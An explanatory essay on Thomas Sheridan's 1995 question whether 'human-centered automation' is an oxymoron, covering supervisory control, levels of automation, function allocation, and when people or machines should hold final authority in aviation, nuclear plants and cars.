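# Thomas B. Sheridan on whether "human-centered automation" is an oxymoron

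## The phrase, the paper and the question

Human-centered automation is an approach to designing machines that share work with people. NASA researchers were using the phrase in aviation by the end of the 1980s, and within a few years engineers were also applying it to air traffic control and nuclear power plants. In October 1995 Thomas B. Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave a conference paper titled "Human centered automation: oxymoron or common sense?" Sheridan said the phrase was fashionable and few people understood precisely what it meant. He also doubted that people would do well in the jobs such automation usually left them.

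In this debate, automation means a device or system that does, partly or fully, what a human operator used to do, as the National Research Council defined it in its chapter *Automation* (1997). An operator is whoever runs or oversees the system, such as a pilot, an air traffic controller or a driver. Cruise control in a car counts as automation. The electric starter motor used to count too, but people no longer think of cranking an engine as a person's job. Automation in this sense changes somebody's work, and the argument over the phrase "human-centered automation" is about what that person should do now.

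### Sheridan and supervisory control

Sheridan was a professor of engineering and applied psychology and, according to the author's note in his *Automation as alien* (2014), a private pilot. He helped found research on supervisory control, in which a person plans, instructs, monitors and intervenes while a computer does the moment-to-moment control.

The idea grew out of work in the 1960s on operating vehicles and mechanical arms on the Moon from Earth. A radio signal takes more than two seconds to get there and back, so an operator who tries to steer the arm directly is always reacting to an old picture. To avoid this, the operator would send the arm a short-range goal, let a computer on the Moon handle the movements, and then set the next goal.

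Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening and learning from experience. An airline crew may do all five in one flight. The pilots plan the route and the landing and enter both into the flight management computer, which then navigates while they watch. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, gave an example of what intervening can involve. A crew flying north has programmed an automatic landing on Runway 01. The controller then reports very strong south winds and sends them to Runway 19, which is the same strip from the other end. That approach lies over mountains and has no equipment for an automatic landing. The pilots have to disconnect the autopilot and fly the approach by hand, under time pressure, after a long stretch of watching. They then use what they learned when they make their next plan.

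The National Research Council's panel compared the supervisor to a mother who thinks ahead for a child, tells the child explicitly what to do, and then watches while the child acts. Sheridan listed the same functions in *Automation*, a short undated statement, and added diagnosing problems, but he conceded that it was "still difficult to understand the proper human role in each different context."

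### The ten levels

How much the supervisor hands over can change within a single flight. Pilots usually handle both direction and height themselves at takeoff, Inagaki noted, often leave both to the automation in cruise, and may take one of them back for the descent. Sheridan's levels of automation put numbers on the steps between doing everything by hand and having no part in the matter. The scale goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on undersea machines that a person works from a distance. In the version that the National Research Council printed in 1997, the steps run like this:

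| Level | What the computer does | What the person can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Everything |
| 2 | Lays out all the options | Choose and act |
| 3 | Cuts the options down to a few | Choose and act |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Take the advice or leave it, and act |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation once the person agrees | Agree or refuse |
| 6 | Carries it out after a set time unless the person objects | Veto it, while the time lasts |
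| 7 | Acts, and always reports afterwards | Read the report |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if the person asks | Ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it decides to | Wait to hear |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Nothing |

At level 6 the operator can still veto the computer's decision, though in practice a slow or distracted operator may miss the chance. At level 7 the computer acts first, and the operator, in the panel's words, "cannot influence the decision." The operator has no authority left by then, so the steps from level 7 to level 9 mostly take away information.

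A high level of automation is not bad in itself. The panel guessed that most people would want a washing machine at level 7 or above and a babysitting robot at level 2 or 1, if they wanted one at all. Inagaki puts the collision-avoidance device in airliners at level 4, because it tells the pilots to climb or descend and leaves the flying to them.

Pilots and controllers had debated for years whether operators should stay "in the loop", taking part in the continuing cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. Sheridan replied in 2014 that the real dispute was over which level of the scale to use, and that the choice was not binary.

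A weakness of the scale is that it has only one dimension, so more automation looks like less human control. Inagaki recounts that in 2000 Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens made the scale more flexible by assigning separate levels of automation to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, went further and argued that good design can offer high levels of both human control and automation.

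### Where the phrase came from

In the 1970s and early 1980s, the aviation industry tended to automate as much as it could. New airliners had two pilots instead of a crew of three, and computers did much of the work of navigating and running the aircraft's systems. In a report for NASA, *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, Billings (1991) found that US accident rates had stayed level or fallen during the ten years that highly automated two-pilot aircraft had been in service. Crashes in which a crew flies an aircraft into the ground while still in control of it had dropped sharply since 1975, when automatic ground warnings came in.

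But Billings also saw a new class of accident, in which the crew and the automation went wrong together. In crashes at Detroit and Dallas, the pilots had apparently not checked that the aircraft was set up properly for takeoff, and the automatic warning that should have alerted them did not work. At Bangalore, the automation of an Indian Airlines A320 worked as its designers intended, but in a mode that was unsafe for the circumstances. Incident reports also showed that, after years of dependable service, crews were treating some alerting devices as their first line of defense, although airlines had installed them as a second.

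The new flight computers had also changed pilots' work, Billings wrote, replacing routine navigation with programming and more monitoring. Forecasters expected passenger numbers to rise 75% by the end of the century, so even a steady accident rate would mean more crashes.

In 1989 the Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, complained that nobody had a scientifically based philosophy for dividing tasks between the machine and the pilot. Billings's report was largely a response to that complaint. The phrase "human-centered automation" was already in use. At NASA's *Aviation Safety/Automation Program Conference* (1990), which met in October 1989, the engineer William Rouse gave the keynote on human-centered automation and said that humans should be "in charge." Billings and a colleague, Curtis Graeber, spoke on turning it into a philosophy. Harty Stoll of Boeing listed the benefits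 of cockpit automation and its problems, including boredom and crews who rely on the automation until they are less able to manage without it.

Dekker recalls in *Human-centred automation for ATM* that Charles Billings was a flight surgeon who had worked with pilots for decades and moved from NASA to Ohio State University. Billings defined human-centered automation as automation "designed to work cooperatively with human operators in the pursuit of stated objectives." Almost any designer could claim to meet this definition, because it includes no test of cooperation and no rule for dividing the work between people and machines.

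Billings excluded both extremes from human-centered automation. A fully autonomous system is not human-centered, "by definition", because the person has no critical role once the designers have finished, and a fully manual system has no automation. Nearly all real systems lie in between, and for these Billings offered a set of principles, starting with the principle that the human operator must be in command.

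The National Research Council's panel thought that Billings's approach would seem to exclude complete autonomy in complex thinking tasks, and gave levels 9 and 10 of Sheridan's scale as examples. The operator has no say at levels 7 and 8 either, so it is unclear whether the approach excludes those levels too.

The phrase's vagueness probably helped it spread. It gave a name to an existing complaint. The aviation journalist David Learmount reported NASA researchers' view that the new screen-based "glass cockpits" had made the pilot more of a monitor and less of a commander. The phrase also had a convenient opposite in "technology-centered" design, in which engineers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people, an approach few designers would want to admit to. Other industries had their own reasons to borrow the phrase. *Development of a framework of human-centered automation for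 the nuclear industry* adopted NASA's framework and warned that power plants could otherwise expect the kind of unpleasant surprises that airlines had already had.

### The 1995 paper

Billings had thanked Sheridan, among others, for help with the drafts of the 1991 report. Sheridan presented his doubts at the International Conference on Systems, Man and Cybernetics, which the engineers' association IEEE held in Vancouver from 22 to 25 October 1995.

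In the three-sentence abstract of *Human centered automation* (1995), Sheridan makes two complaints. Human-centered automation is "currently a fashionable idea", but its precise meaning is "not well or commonly understood." Designers also regard the human as essential for monitoring the automation, supervising "subordinate but presumably less intelligent subsystems", and stepping in when the automation fails, but Sheridan wrote that it had become evident that a human in these roles "may not perform well."

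These complaints do not depend on each other. A vague phrase can still describe good designs, and someone could tighten the definition. The second complaint is harder to fix. Monitoring, supervising and standing by are more or less what remains for a person once a computer handles the moment-to-moment control, and they are the core of the supervisory role that Sheridan had spent much of his career describing. If people are bad at these tasks, a system that keeps a person in it to do them is human-centered in name only, which would make the phrase something like an oxymoron.

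It also seems common sense, as in the other half of the title, that machines should suit the people who work with them, and poor monitoring might just be a reason to design them better. Sheridan did not choose between the two views in the abstract. His cautious "may" is also compatible with people monitoring some systems well.

### From the paper to the book

The argument continued in a report on air traffic control. Members of a congressional subcommittee had worried that new automation would push controllers aside and leave them less able to monitor the process, intervene when software failed, or take over by hand. They wanted to protect much the same roles that Sheridan doubted people could fill. In the fall of 1994, at the request of the Federal Aviation Administration, the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science and engineering, set up a panel on the question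 that included Sheridan.

The panel published its first results as the National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997). Raja Parasuraman, a psychologist at Catholic University, was mainly responsible for the chapter on automation, and Sheridan and David Hopkin contributed sections to it. The preface calls the whole report the panel's collective product, so the chapter is good evidence of how the argument developed but weaker evidence of what Sheridan himself thought in Vancouver.

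Sheridan's influence on the National Research Council's chapter is still easy to see. The chapter repeats the abstract's remark about fashion and meaning almost word for word, and near the beginning it includes the sentence about monitoring, supervising and stepping in. In small changes from the 1995 wording, the 1997 chapter calls the human "important" rather than "essential" and no longer describes the subsystems as "presumably less intelligent."

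A larger difference is that the panel was much more hopeful than the 1995 abstract about the human failings. It wrote that overtrust, mistrust, heavy workload and poor awareness of what the system is doing are not inevitable results of automation, and attributed them to poor design. But the panel was no happier with the phrase, for which it listed eighteen possible meanings, many of them undesirable or in conflict with one another.

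Sheridan kept returning to the subject. At the 1997 meeting of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, he organized and chaired a debate on whether anyone can ever divide work rationally between people and machines. Harold Van Cott and Richard Pew argued that nobody can, and David Woods and Peter Hancock argued against them. Sheridan, Hancock and colleagues (1998) summarized the debate in *Can The Allocation of Function Between Humans and Machines Ever be Done*.

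In 2002 Sheridan published a book, *Humans and Automation*. Andrew (2003), in a review, described a long central part on design and a later one on wider problems, such as the loss of dignity when a person becomes a "button-pusher." In the book, Sheridan asked when a human should be able to override an automatic system and when the system should override the human. He wanted designers to stop comparing people with machines as rivals for the same job. In a passage that Inagaki quotes, he said they should keep the facts about what each does best, because people and machines are complementary. Sheridan also reviewed the various definitions of human-centered automation and still found probable contradictions among them.

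## What the phrase can mean, and the objection to each meaning

Of the eighteen meanings the National Research Council's panel listed in 1997, eight are fairly concrete requirements. The system should keep the operator informed and involved, let the operator monitor it, monitor the operator in return, behave predictably, be easy to train people on, resemble other models the same person operates, and give each part knowledge of the others' intent. All except the resemblance to other models have close counterparts in Billings's design principles. The panel said little about each requirement but did see practical problems. For example, it was unclear how automation could follow a controller's high-level decisions without asking about them, and controllers may dislike being asked repeatedly.

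The other ten meanings are broader, and the panel raised objections to each. These meanings may be Sheridan's own. According to Inagaki (2006), in *Design of human–machine interactions in light of domain-dependence of human-centered automation*, Sheridan's 2002 book distinguishes ten meanings. Inagaki does not list them, so the matching number only suggests that they are the same ten.

### Giving each task to whoever does it best

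The first meaning on the list sounds the most sensible: people should do what people do best, and machines should do what machines do best. Engineers call this kind of decision function allocation, and most discussions of it start from a report that the National Research Council published in 1951, also about air traffic control. The psychologist Paul Fitts edited the report, which included eleven statements comparing people with the machines of the day:

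| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
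| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Engineers later nicknamed it the MABA-MABA list, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Taken literally, it means a designer should automate everything in the right-hand column and leave the rest to the operator. But real tasks rarely fit in one column. Watching a radar screen for faint blips for eight hours fits both: people are better at detecting faint signals, and machines are better at repetitive, routine tasks. The list has no rule for deciding which entry takes priority.

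Sheridan wrote in 2002, in a passage Inagaki quotes, that a designer needs data that depend on the context, and that "these data are mostly unavailable." Inagaki adds that an operator who outperforms the machine at the start of a shift may not do so when tired or short of time, so designers have to decide who does what and when. The machines have also changed. The 1951 report acknowledged that its authors could not foresee what machines people would build, and by 2014 Sheridan considered the list "well out of date."

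Even a correct allocation, in which designers automate everything that machines do better, might not help much if the operator must then monitor the automation and keep track of all the variables it handles. The National Research Council's panel asked whether such a system would be any safer or more efficient, but did not answer.

Sheridan's complaint in Vancouver was at least 44 years old, since it had appeared in the same 1951 report as the Fitts list. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, point out that the report urged "great caution" in assuming that people can monitor complex automatic machines and take over when they break down. It also warned that pilots who rely too much on an autopilot may lose some of their skill in flying by hand.

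Designers who ignore the list may use a cruder method, such as the technology-centered approach, which Inagaki calls leftover allocation, or economic allocation, which keeps a person on any task where wages cost less than a machine. Designers using either method don't consider whether the tasks left to people add up to a job that somebody can do well. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator rather than eliminate them.

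### Can anyone allocate tasks rationally?

In 1993 Robert Fuld, writing from experience, attacked formal function allocation as a problematic and frustrating way to design anything. Hancock and Scallen (1996), in *The Future of Function Allocation*, noted that major textbooks still championed the method and that nobody had answered Fuld. The following year, Sheridan chaired a debate on the strongest form of the criticism, the motion that designers can "never" allocate functions on a rational basis. Alphonse Chapanis, who co-wrote the 1951 report, commented at the end.

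Several published arguments support the motion. In one, Hancock and Scallen called the allocation problem "chronically underspecified" at every point in the design process, because nobody can describe all the tasks in the terms the list requires.

Another objection is that the comparison is biased toward machines. De Winter and Dodou quote the psychologist James Reason's 1987 version, which says that a machine should perform any task you can describe exactly, and that only a person's ill-defined flexibility will do for the rest. The better a designer specifies a task, the weaker the case for giving it to a person. By 1962, Fitts had noticed much the same paradox and considered the attempt to make a list "trivial and somewhat misleading."

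Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, object that automation "transforms human practice." Taking one task away from a controller changes the rest of the job too. The controller learns new routines and drops old ones, so the strengths and weaknesses that the designer compared at the start are no longer the right ones to compare. Dekker and Woods would rather ask how to make people and machines work well together.

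Oddly, Woods and Hancock both spoke against the motion in 1997. They may have taken that side for the sake of the debate, or they may have thought that designers can divide work rationally without a list of this kind, which is a consistent position.

The main argument on their side is that somebody has to decide how to divide the work between people and machines. Every finished system divides it somehow, and an engineer cannot work out from a theory of partnership whether to automate a particular function. De Winter and Dodou cite Lintern's remark that nobody who wants to engage with engineers can seriously abandon the question. They also report Sheridan's complaint, from 2004, that nobody had yet worked out in useful terms what human-machine cooperation meant. This is also a problem for Billings's definition of human-centered automation, which depends on the word "cooperatively."

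Designers do seem able to reason about some parts of the decision. A review from Idaho National Laboratory, *function allocation myths process and emerging methods*, begins with two questions, whether full automation is mandatory, for instance for safety, and whether it is achievable. Designers need to divide the work only if at least one answer is no.

De Winter and Dodou go further and defend the list itself. They argue that it is a good scientific theory, simple and general, because it matches what industries do, which is to give machines the routine work and people the diagnosis and planning. But they also say that its purpose is to explain allocations designers have already made, not to guide new ones. They thus more or less concede the panel's point that the list supplies no procedure.

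"Never" is probably too strong. Designers can rule out bad allocations, try the others in a simulator and revise them when operators struggle, and it would be strange to call this irrational. But on this account they find out whether a person or a machine does a task better by designing and testing the system, so an instruction to give each task to whichever does it better is not much use to them at the start.

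### Who is in control

Keeping the operator in the loop can mean full manual control, or only that the automation tolerates occasional intervention. The National Research Council's panel objected that sometimes the operator should be out of the loop altogether. Early in the development of nuclear reactors, engineers agreed that certain safety operations after a loss of coolant had to be fully automatic because a person under stress was too slow and unreliable. The industry later made it standard practice to automate any safety action that must happen within ten minutes of a major event, while the operator watches without touching the controls. This practice could be called human-centered because it accounts for how stress affects people, even though it takes the operator out of the loop.

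"Human-centered automation" can mean that a human should keep final authority over the automation. The panel objected that people are less reliable than machines and that shutting off the automation may take longer than the process allows.

The phrase can also mean making the operator a supervisor, but a supervisor is outside the inner control loop for varying periods, so this meaning is in tension with the previous ones. The panel compared the operator to a boss, who may not know in detail what the employees are doing and probably knows less with each added layer of middle management.

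### Easier jobs, more power and fewer mistakes

Some people take human-centered automation to mean a job that is easier or more satisfying. The National Research Council's panel noted that a job may be easiest when the operator is doing nothing or doing it badly. Easy work can also make people bored and drowsy. What satisfies the operator may not satisfy the management, the customer or the public, and a comfortable workload can become very uncomfortable on an abnormal day. These objections don't justify making work unpleasant, but they do make ease a poor guide unless everything else stays the same.

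Empowering the operator is dangerous if the operator is misguided. The panel added David Hopkin's concern that routinely accepting a computer's solutions may hide a controller's incompetence, so nobody knows whom they are empowering.

It also cited the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1964 book *God and Golem, Inc.* In Jewish tradition, a golem is a monster that carries out its orders. Wiener's theme, as the panel put it, was that a computer does what it is programmed to do, whether or not the programmer intended it. When a computer controls fast hardware, it can do a lot of damage before anyone stops it. Sheridan used the same book to make the same point in 2014, so he may well have written this passage of the chapter.

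Sheridan's example was the crash of Asiana Flight 214 at San Francisco in 2013, in which the automation gave the pilot plenty of power over the aircraft, but the pilot did not know what the commands would do. The pilot wanted to descend faster and selected an autopilot mode that instead began a climb, because the aircraft was below the altitude set in the system. The pilot then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle, which put the automatic throttle into a mode that does not control airspeed. None of the three pilots watching noticed the change, and the aircraft hit the seawall.

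Many engineers would prefer to design out human error and keep people's responses as uniform as possible. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) traces this aim to Fitts and argues that human engineering tried from the start to make people perform more reliably, like the machines they worked with.

The National Research Council's panel objected that the same behavior can be an error in one situation and solve a problem in another. On several Apollo missions, ground controllers had to "fool the computer" with nonstandard instructions to get around bugs and failures. A system that blocked every departure from procedure would have blocked those instructions. Operators also need some room to experiment so they can learn how the system behaves. The panel's argument is strongest for failures that no procedure covers, and much weaker for ordinary slips, such as pressing the wrong switch, which teach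 operators little.

### Trust and information

Operators' trust in automation is good only if the automation is trustworthy. The National Research Council's panel gave the example of a cruise ship that ran aground off Nantucket Island after its satellite navigation failed silently. The crew had not checked the other sources that would have shown the ship was off course.

Too little trust is also a problem, and better sensors may not fix it. The panel described a warning system that catches 99.9% of hazards and gives a false alarm on 5.94% of safe occasions. If one occasion in a thousand is hazardous, then in 100,000 occasions the system will catch practically all of the 100 hazards, but it will also give about 5,900 false alarms. Only about one alarm in sixty will be real. In a laboratory study that the panel cites, people responded more slowly to real alarms as the chance that an alarm was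 real fell from 75% to 25%.

Designers could make the system less sensitive, but then it would miss hazards or warn too late. If a car's collision warning system never gave a false alarm, a driver might hear it for the first time just before a crash and not react promptly. Designers therefore have to aim for trust that matches the machine's real performance. This is harder to achieve than trust in general, because people build trust slowly and a failure can come without warning.

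Another meaning is that the computer should tell the operator everything he or she might want to know. The National Research Council cites the cockpit of the Boeing 707 and the control panel at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant that had a serious accident in 1979, as examples of where this leads. Both displayed so much that people could not find what they needed when they needed it. Newer control rooms show less at once and supply the rest on request. But in an emergency, an operator may forget how to ask, or may ask for one variable and think the answer is for another.

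The computer can instead guess which screen the operator needs and display it, but it will sometimes guess wrong. Some pilots described the resulting stream of unrequested advice as "killing us with kindness."

Designers can sometimes serve operators better by withholding information. Inagaki describes an aircraft whose engine catches fire during takeoff. Even if the sensors detect the fire, the designers may have deliberately set the bell to stay silent until the aircraft has climbed to, say, 400 feet, or until 25 seconds after it reaches the speed at which the pilots commit to taking off.

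The tenth meaning is to find the best combination of human and automatic control, with "best" defined by explicit objectives. The National Research Council's panel answered that it is usually impossible, or at least very difficult, to state a system's objectives precisely enough for mathematical optimization. Planners then tend to focus on one or two things they can count and ignore others that may matter more. And if the best combination shifts from moment to moment, people may not know who is in charge.

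### One conflict adviser, four meanings

The objections so far mostly apply to one meaning at a time, but a designer who adopts the phrase has to satisfy several at once. The trouble this causes is easiest to see in a single device, such as the planned adviser for air traffic controllers that the National Research Council's panel discussed. It would suggest how to resolve a potential conflict, meaning that two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other.

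If each task should go to the human or computer that does it best, the computer should work out the solution, because it calculates faster than a controller and can follow many aircraft at once. This points to at least level 5 on Sheridan's scale, where the controller's remaining task is to approve the solution.

If the controller should stay in the loop, the computer should withhold its solution at least until the controller has tried to find one. People remember changes better when they make them than when they watch something else make them. The panel cites an early study by Whitfield and colleagues (1980), in which controllers who used a computer's resolutions reported losing their mental picture of the traffic.

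If the goal is to make the controller's job easier, the adviser should offer one ready-made answer that the controller can accept with a keystroke, especially when traffic is heavy. But Whitfield's controllers tended to use the computer's answers precisely when they were busy and short of time, which is also when accepting them may reduce awareness the most.

If the controller should have advice about everything, the adviser should show the alternatives instead of one answer, with the reasons for each and the other aircraft they would affect. This is closer to level 2, and it gives a busy controller more to read.

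A reasonable compromise would be for the adviser to point out the conflict early, wait for the controller's own solution, check it, and make a suggestion only when time is running short. A longer wait helps the controller maintain an understanding of the traffic but leaves less time to act. Sheridan asked in 2014 whether a controller alerted to a conflict by automation would have time to drop another task, understand the situation, decide and contact the aircraft. A ten-second wait and a two-minute wait could equally be called "human-centered", so the phrase doesn't help a designer choose between them.

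### What the list proves

The phrase is therefore useless as a specification. Two companies could build advisers that behave in opposite ways, and a buyer who had asked only for human-centered automation could not reject either. The National Research Council's panel was less critical. It granted that the concept offers a general framework but said that it "cannot provide specific details on particular automation components." The phrase may also do some harm as a slogan, because it lets a designer claim credit for one meaning while neglecting the others.

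The ten aims are not necessarily bad. Many of the panel's objections apply to an extreme form of an aim, such as advice about *everything* or empowerment "to the greatest extent possible." A designer who wants well-founded trust and a manageable amount of advice has already accepted much of the criticism. The conflict between supervising and staying in the inner loop is harder to resolve, because a supervisor has to leave that loop for a while.

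A defender of the phrase can also reply that design goals normally conflict. Car buyers want a car to be light, strong and cheap, but the conflict between these goals doesn't make "a good car" a contradiction. Engineers trade the goals off against each other and could do the same with workload and awareness.

This reply is right about the conflicts, but it is a weaker defense of the phrase than it seems. A car's engineers can measure its weight and price, and regulators set a minimum for crash safety, but designers of a conflict adviser have no agreed figure for how much awareness a controller may lose in exchange for a lighter workload. To make that trade, they need at least to know which meanings take priority, and the phrase does not specify this. Billings partly specified it by putting human command first.

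## When a person should have final authority

Billings based human command on responsibility. In US aviation, the pilot in command bears ultimate responsibility for the safety of the flight, and federal regulations give that pilot almost unlimited authority to protect it. Billings treated this as an axiom and derived the other principles from it. A pilot who is responsible for a flight must be in command of it. To command it, the pilot must be involved, either by flying the aircraft or by managing the systems that fly it, and must therefore be informed. Because automation can fail, the pilot must also be able to monitor it, which is possible only if it normally behaves predictably. Pilots can fail too, so the automation should monitor them, and each needs information about what the other is trying to do.

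Dekker, once Billings's research assistant, recalls Billings making the same argument about air traffic control. Researchers on "free flight", in which aircraft would choose their own routes, accepted that controllers could not spot every conflict themselves and would have to rely on automation. Billings objected that everyone would still hold the controllers responsible, and that nobody can fairly be held responsible for something without full authority over it.

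Billings also had a practical argument. Weather and machinery produce surprises, such as the catastrophic engine failure on a United Airlines DC-10 at Sioux City in 1989, and people can reason by analogy when nothing in their experience fits. Digital systems also tend to fail in unpredicted ways, so someone has to be there to notice and take over. Unlike the argument from responsibility, this one depends on what computers can do and could weaken as they improve.

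Billings wrote that automation should never assume command "except in pre-defined situations." In the same report, he predicted that designers would soon want warning systems for terrain, other aircraft and wind shear to act on their own, and asked whether anyone should permit it. In 2006 Inagaki pointed out that nobody had fully clarified what the pre-defined situations were. This is a serious gap, because a long enough list of exceptions would leave little of the rule.

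### Reliability, time and limits

The National Research Council's panel doubted the rule that a person should have final authority, since people are unreliable and may step in too late. It granted that many people feel more comfortable knowing that a human is ultimately in charge, but thought the right final authority probably depends on context.

The nuclear industry's ten-minute rule for safety actions is a good example of a pre-defined situation. The operator loses authority under a condition that engineers specified in advance, so nobody has to judge at the time whether the operator is coping.

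The time available can't be the only test, though. Inagaki notes that an airliner's collision-avoidance device alerts the pilots 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft are closest, and that they have to respond within five seconds. The most urgent alert from a modern terrain warning system comes 20 to 30 seconds ahead. Pilots keep the controls in both cases, while a reactor operator with nine minutes does not, probably because the tasks differ. The collision-avoidance device gives a pilot a single instruction, but a reactor operator may first have to work out what has broken.

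Designers can also put conditions on a person's authority without taking it away. The National Research Council's panel suggested that operators might have to answer an "are you sure?" prompt, remove a cover before using a switch, or, before overriding the automation, pass a test of their capability. Launching a ballistic missile can require two officers to turn separate keys, so neither has final authority alone. All of these measures slow people down, which makes them a bad idea where delay is dangerous. They suit cases where the danger is a hasty or unauthorized action.

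Aircraft makers have disagreed about how much authority to leave with the pilot. An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it can fly safely. Software on the Airbus A320 keeps the aircraft inside its envelope, and the crew can override it only by turning off some of the flight control computers. The MD-11 and the Boeing 777 have "soft" limits, which the crew can override.

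Billings favored soft limits. In one incident, the crew of a wide-body airliner had to bank abruptly to 50 degrees to avoid a collision. In several others, pilots exceeded the legal load limits and nearly always recovered the aircraft, though with damage. Hard limits would have prevented these maneuvers. Billings also objected to engine controllers that cut an overspeeding engine to idle without checking whether any other engine was running, and called this "potentially insubordinate automation." The incidents are good evidence that pilots sometimes need to exceed normal limits, but weaker evidence that soft limits save more aircraft overall, because records of such incidents omit the accidents that hard limits prevent.

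### A model of braking

A driver has much less time to react than a pilot, and usually much less training. At most a few seconds pass between a collision warning and the collision. In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) use this case to argue for machine-initiated trading of authority, in which the machine takes control temporarily without a person telling it to. They accept that this breaks Billings's principles, but argue that it may be indispensable "even in the framework of human-centered automation" when safety is a major factor.

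In their main example, the car ahead slows sharply and the driver behind does nothing. A computer monitors the traffic and, if it detects danger, checks whether the driver is braking. If the driver is not, the computer can sound a warning, which Inagaki and Sheridan call support by warning, or apply the brakes itself, which they call support by action. The chances of preventing a crash are:

- Warning: P(danger detected) × P(inaction detected) × P(driver responds)
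- Automatic braking: P(danger detected) × P(inaction detected)

The formulas assume that the computer's two checks fail independently and that the warning and the brakes always work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the computer detects 95% of dangers and 99% of cases in which the driver is not braking, and that drivers respond properly to 70% of warnings. A warning then prevents the crash with probability 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.7, or about 0.66. Automatic braking prevents it with probability 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94. Braking can never do worse than a warning on this measure, because its formula leaves out the probability that the driver responds properly, which is at most 1.

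But nearly all driving is safe, and the computer will sometimes detect a danger that isn't there. Suppose this happens in 1% of safe moments, and there are 10,000 safe moments for every dangerous one. The computer will then intervene wrongly about 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 99 times for each real danger.

| For one dangerous moment and 10,000 safe ones | Warning | Automatic braking |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes prevented | 0.66 | 0.94 |
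| False interventions | 99 false warnings | 99 false brakings |

Automatic braking prevents 0.28 more crashes than a warning does, but it turns 99 false warnings into false brakings. That is about 350 false brakings for each extra crash prevented. A false warning is mostly a nuisance, but a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind. If the false-alarm rate were 0.01% instead of 1%, there would be only about 3.5 false brakings for each extra crash prevented, and the case for automatic braking would be much stronger.

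The formulas therefore show which kind of support prevents more of the crashes it is meant to prevent, but the choice of which kind to install also depends on how bad each error is.

Two further points favor automatic braking over a warning. People respond less readily to an alarm that is usually false, so with 99 false warnings for every real danger, a 70% response rate is probably too high an estimate. Inagaki and Sheridan also note that a computer can reduce false alarms by waiting for more information before it decides. Automatic brakes can wait longer than a warning system can, because a later warning leaves the driver less time to react.

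### Blocking the driver

Inagaki and Sheridan's other case is a driver who is about to do something dangerous. The driver glances at the side mirror more and more often, which suggests a lane change, while a faster car is coming up behind in the next lane. The computer can warn the driver. It can also apply soft protection, which stiffens the steering wheel but lets the driver push through, or hard protection, which ignores the driver's steering for a while.

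Hard protection prevents the most crashes because warnings and soft protection work only if the driver gives up the lane change. All three activate equally often when the lane change is safe, but the consequences differ. A mistaken warning annoys the driver, soft protection requires some extra effort, and hard protection prevents the lane change.

Errors are also harder to avoid in lane changing than in braking. A car's computer can easily detect whether the driver is pressing the brake, but it has to infer an intention to change lanes before the driver acts on it. And no single threshold for "too close" will suit both cautious and confident drivers.

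In driving-simulator studies published in 2007 and 2008, Inagaki and two colleagues compared warnings with automatic action. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking, but they did not fully accept hard protection, which blocked lane changes, even though it prevented accidents better than warnings did. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but may resist one that stops them from doing what they want. The simulated computer made no errors, so drivers were not resisting bad decisions. Real systems do make errors, so resistance on the road could well be stronger.

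Soft protection is a compromise in which the machine acts first but the driver can still take back authority. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour*, notes that drivers sometimes prefer it even though it may prevent fewer errors. Billings wanted much the same arrangement for pilots. Soft protection doesn't work as well for emergency braking, which is over in a few seconds.

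### Crashes and takeoffs

The case for machine authority rested on crash data as well as formulas. In 2006 Inagaki cited a Japanese institute's analysis of 359 head-on and rear-end collisions from 1993 to 2001. Just before the crash, 42.6% of drivers only braked, 5.6% only steered, 13.9% did both and 37.9% did neither. The sample leaves out everyone who braked in time to avoid a crash, so it is weak evidence of how often drivers in general fail to react. But it suggests that a large share of serious mistakes were of the kind that automatic braking addresses. It is less clear how many of these drivers a good warning would have helped.

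Professionals can also fail to act on a warning. In September 2005 a 41,507-ton container ship hit a 19-ton fishing boat off Hokkaido, reportedly after the ship's collision alarm had gone off.

Inagaki's most detailed example is an engine failure during takeoff. Pilots should stop if the aircraft is below a certain speed, called V1, and continue if it is above V1, because too little runway remains to stop. Yet in an analysis of aircraft that overran the runway after a rejected takeoff between 1959 and 1990, 58% of the accidents came from pilots wrongly rejecting the takeoff above V1.

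Inagaki built a probability model of this decision that included the reliability of the warning, the pilot's possible hesitation and how serious each mistake would be. According to the model, the pilot should have authority well below V1, but the computer should have it very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate over whether the warning is correct. Between those speeds, it depends on the situation. The model also revealed a flaw in the "engine failure" warning. It means abort if it appears before V1 and continue if it appears after, so a pilot under pressure has to work out which action to take. Inagaki concluded that pilots could keep authority throughout only if the display showed "go" or "abort" instead.

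Inagaki and colleagues then tried this in a flight simulator. The new display significantly reduced overruns while leaving the pilots in command, but some still occurred. None occurred when the computer could take over and continue the takeoff once it was too late for the pilot to begin stopping before V1. This transfer of authority was narrow enough to define in advance. The simulator results are a weaker guide to how often such a computer would take over wrongly on a real runway.

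Some designers had already given machines this kind of authority in aircraft. Inagaki describes a ground-collision system for combat aircraft that first signals the pilot to pull up. If the pilot does not do so aggressively, the system flies the maneuver itself and returns control once the aircraft has cleared the terrain.

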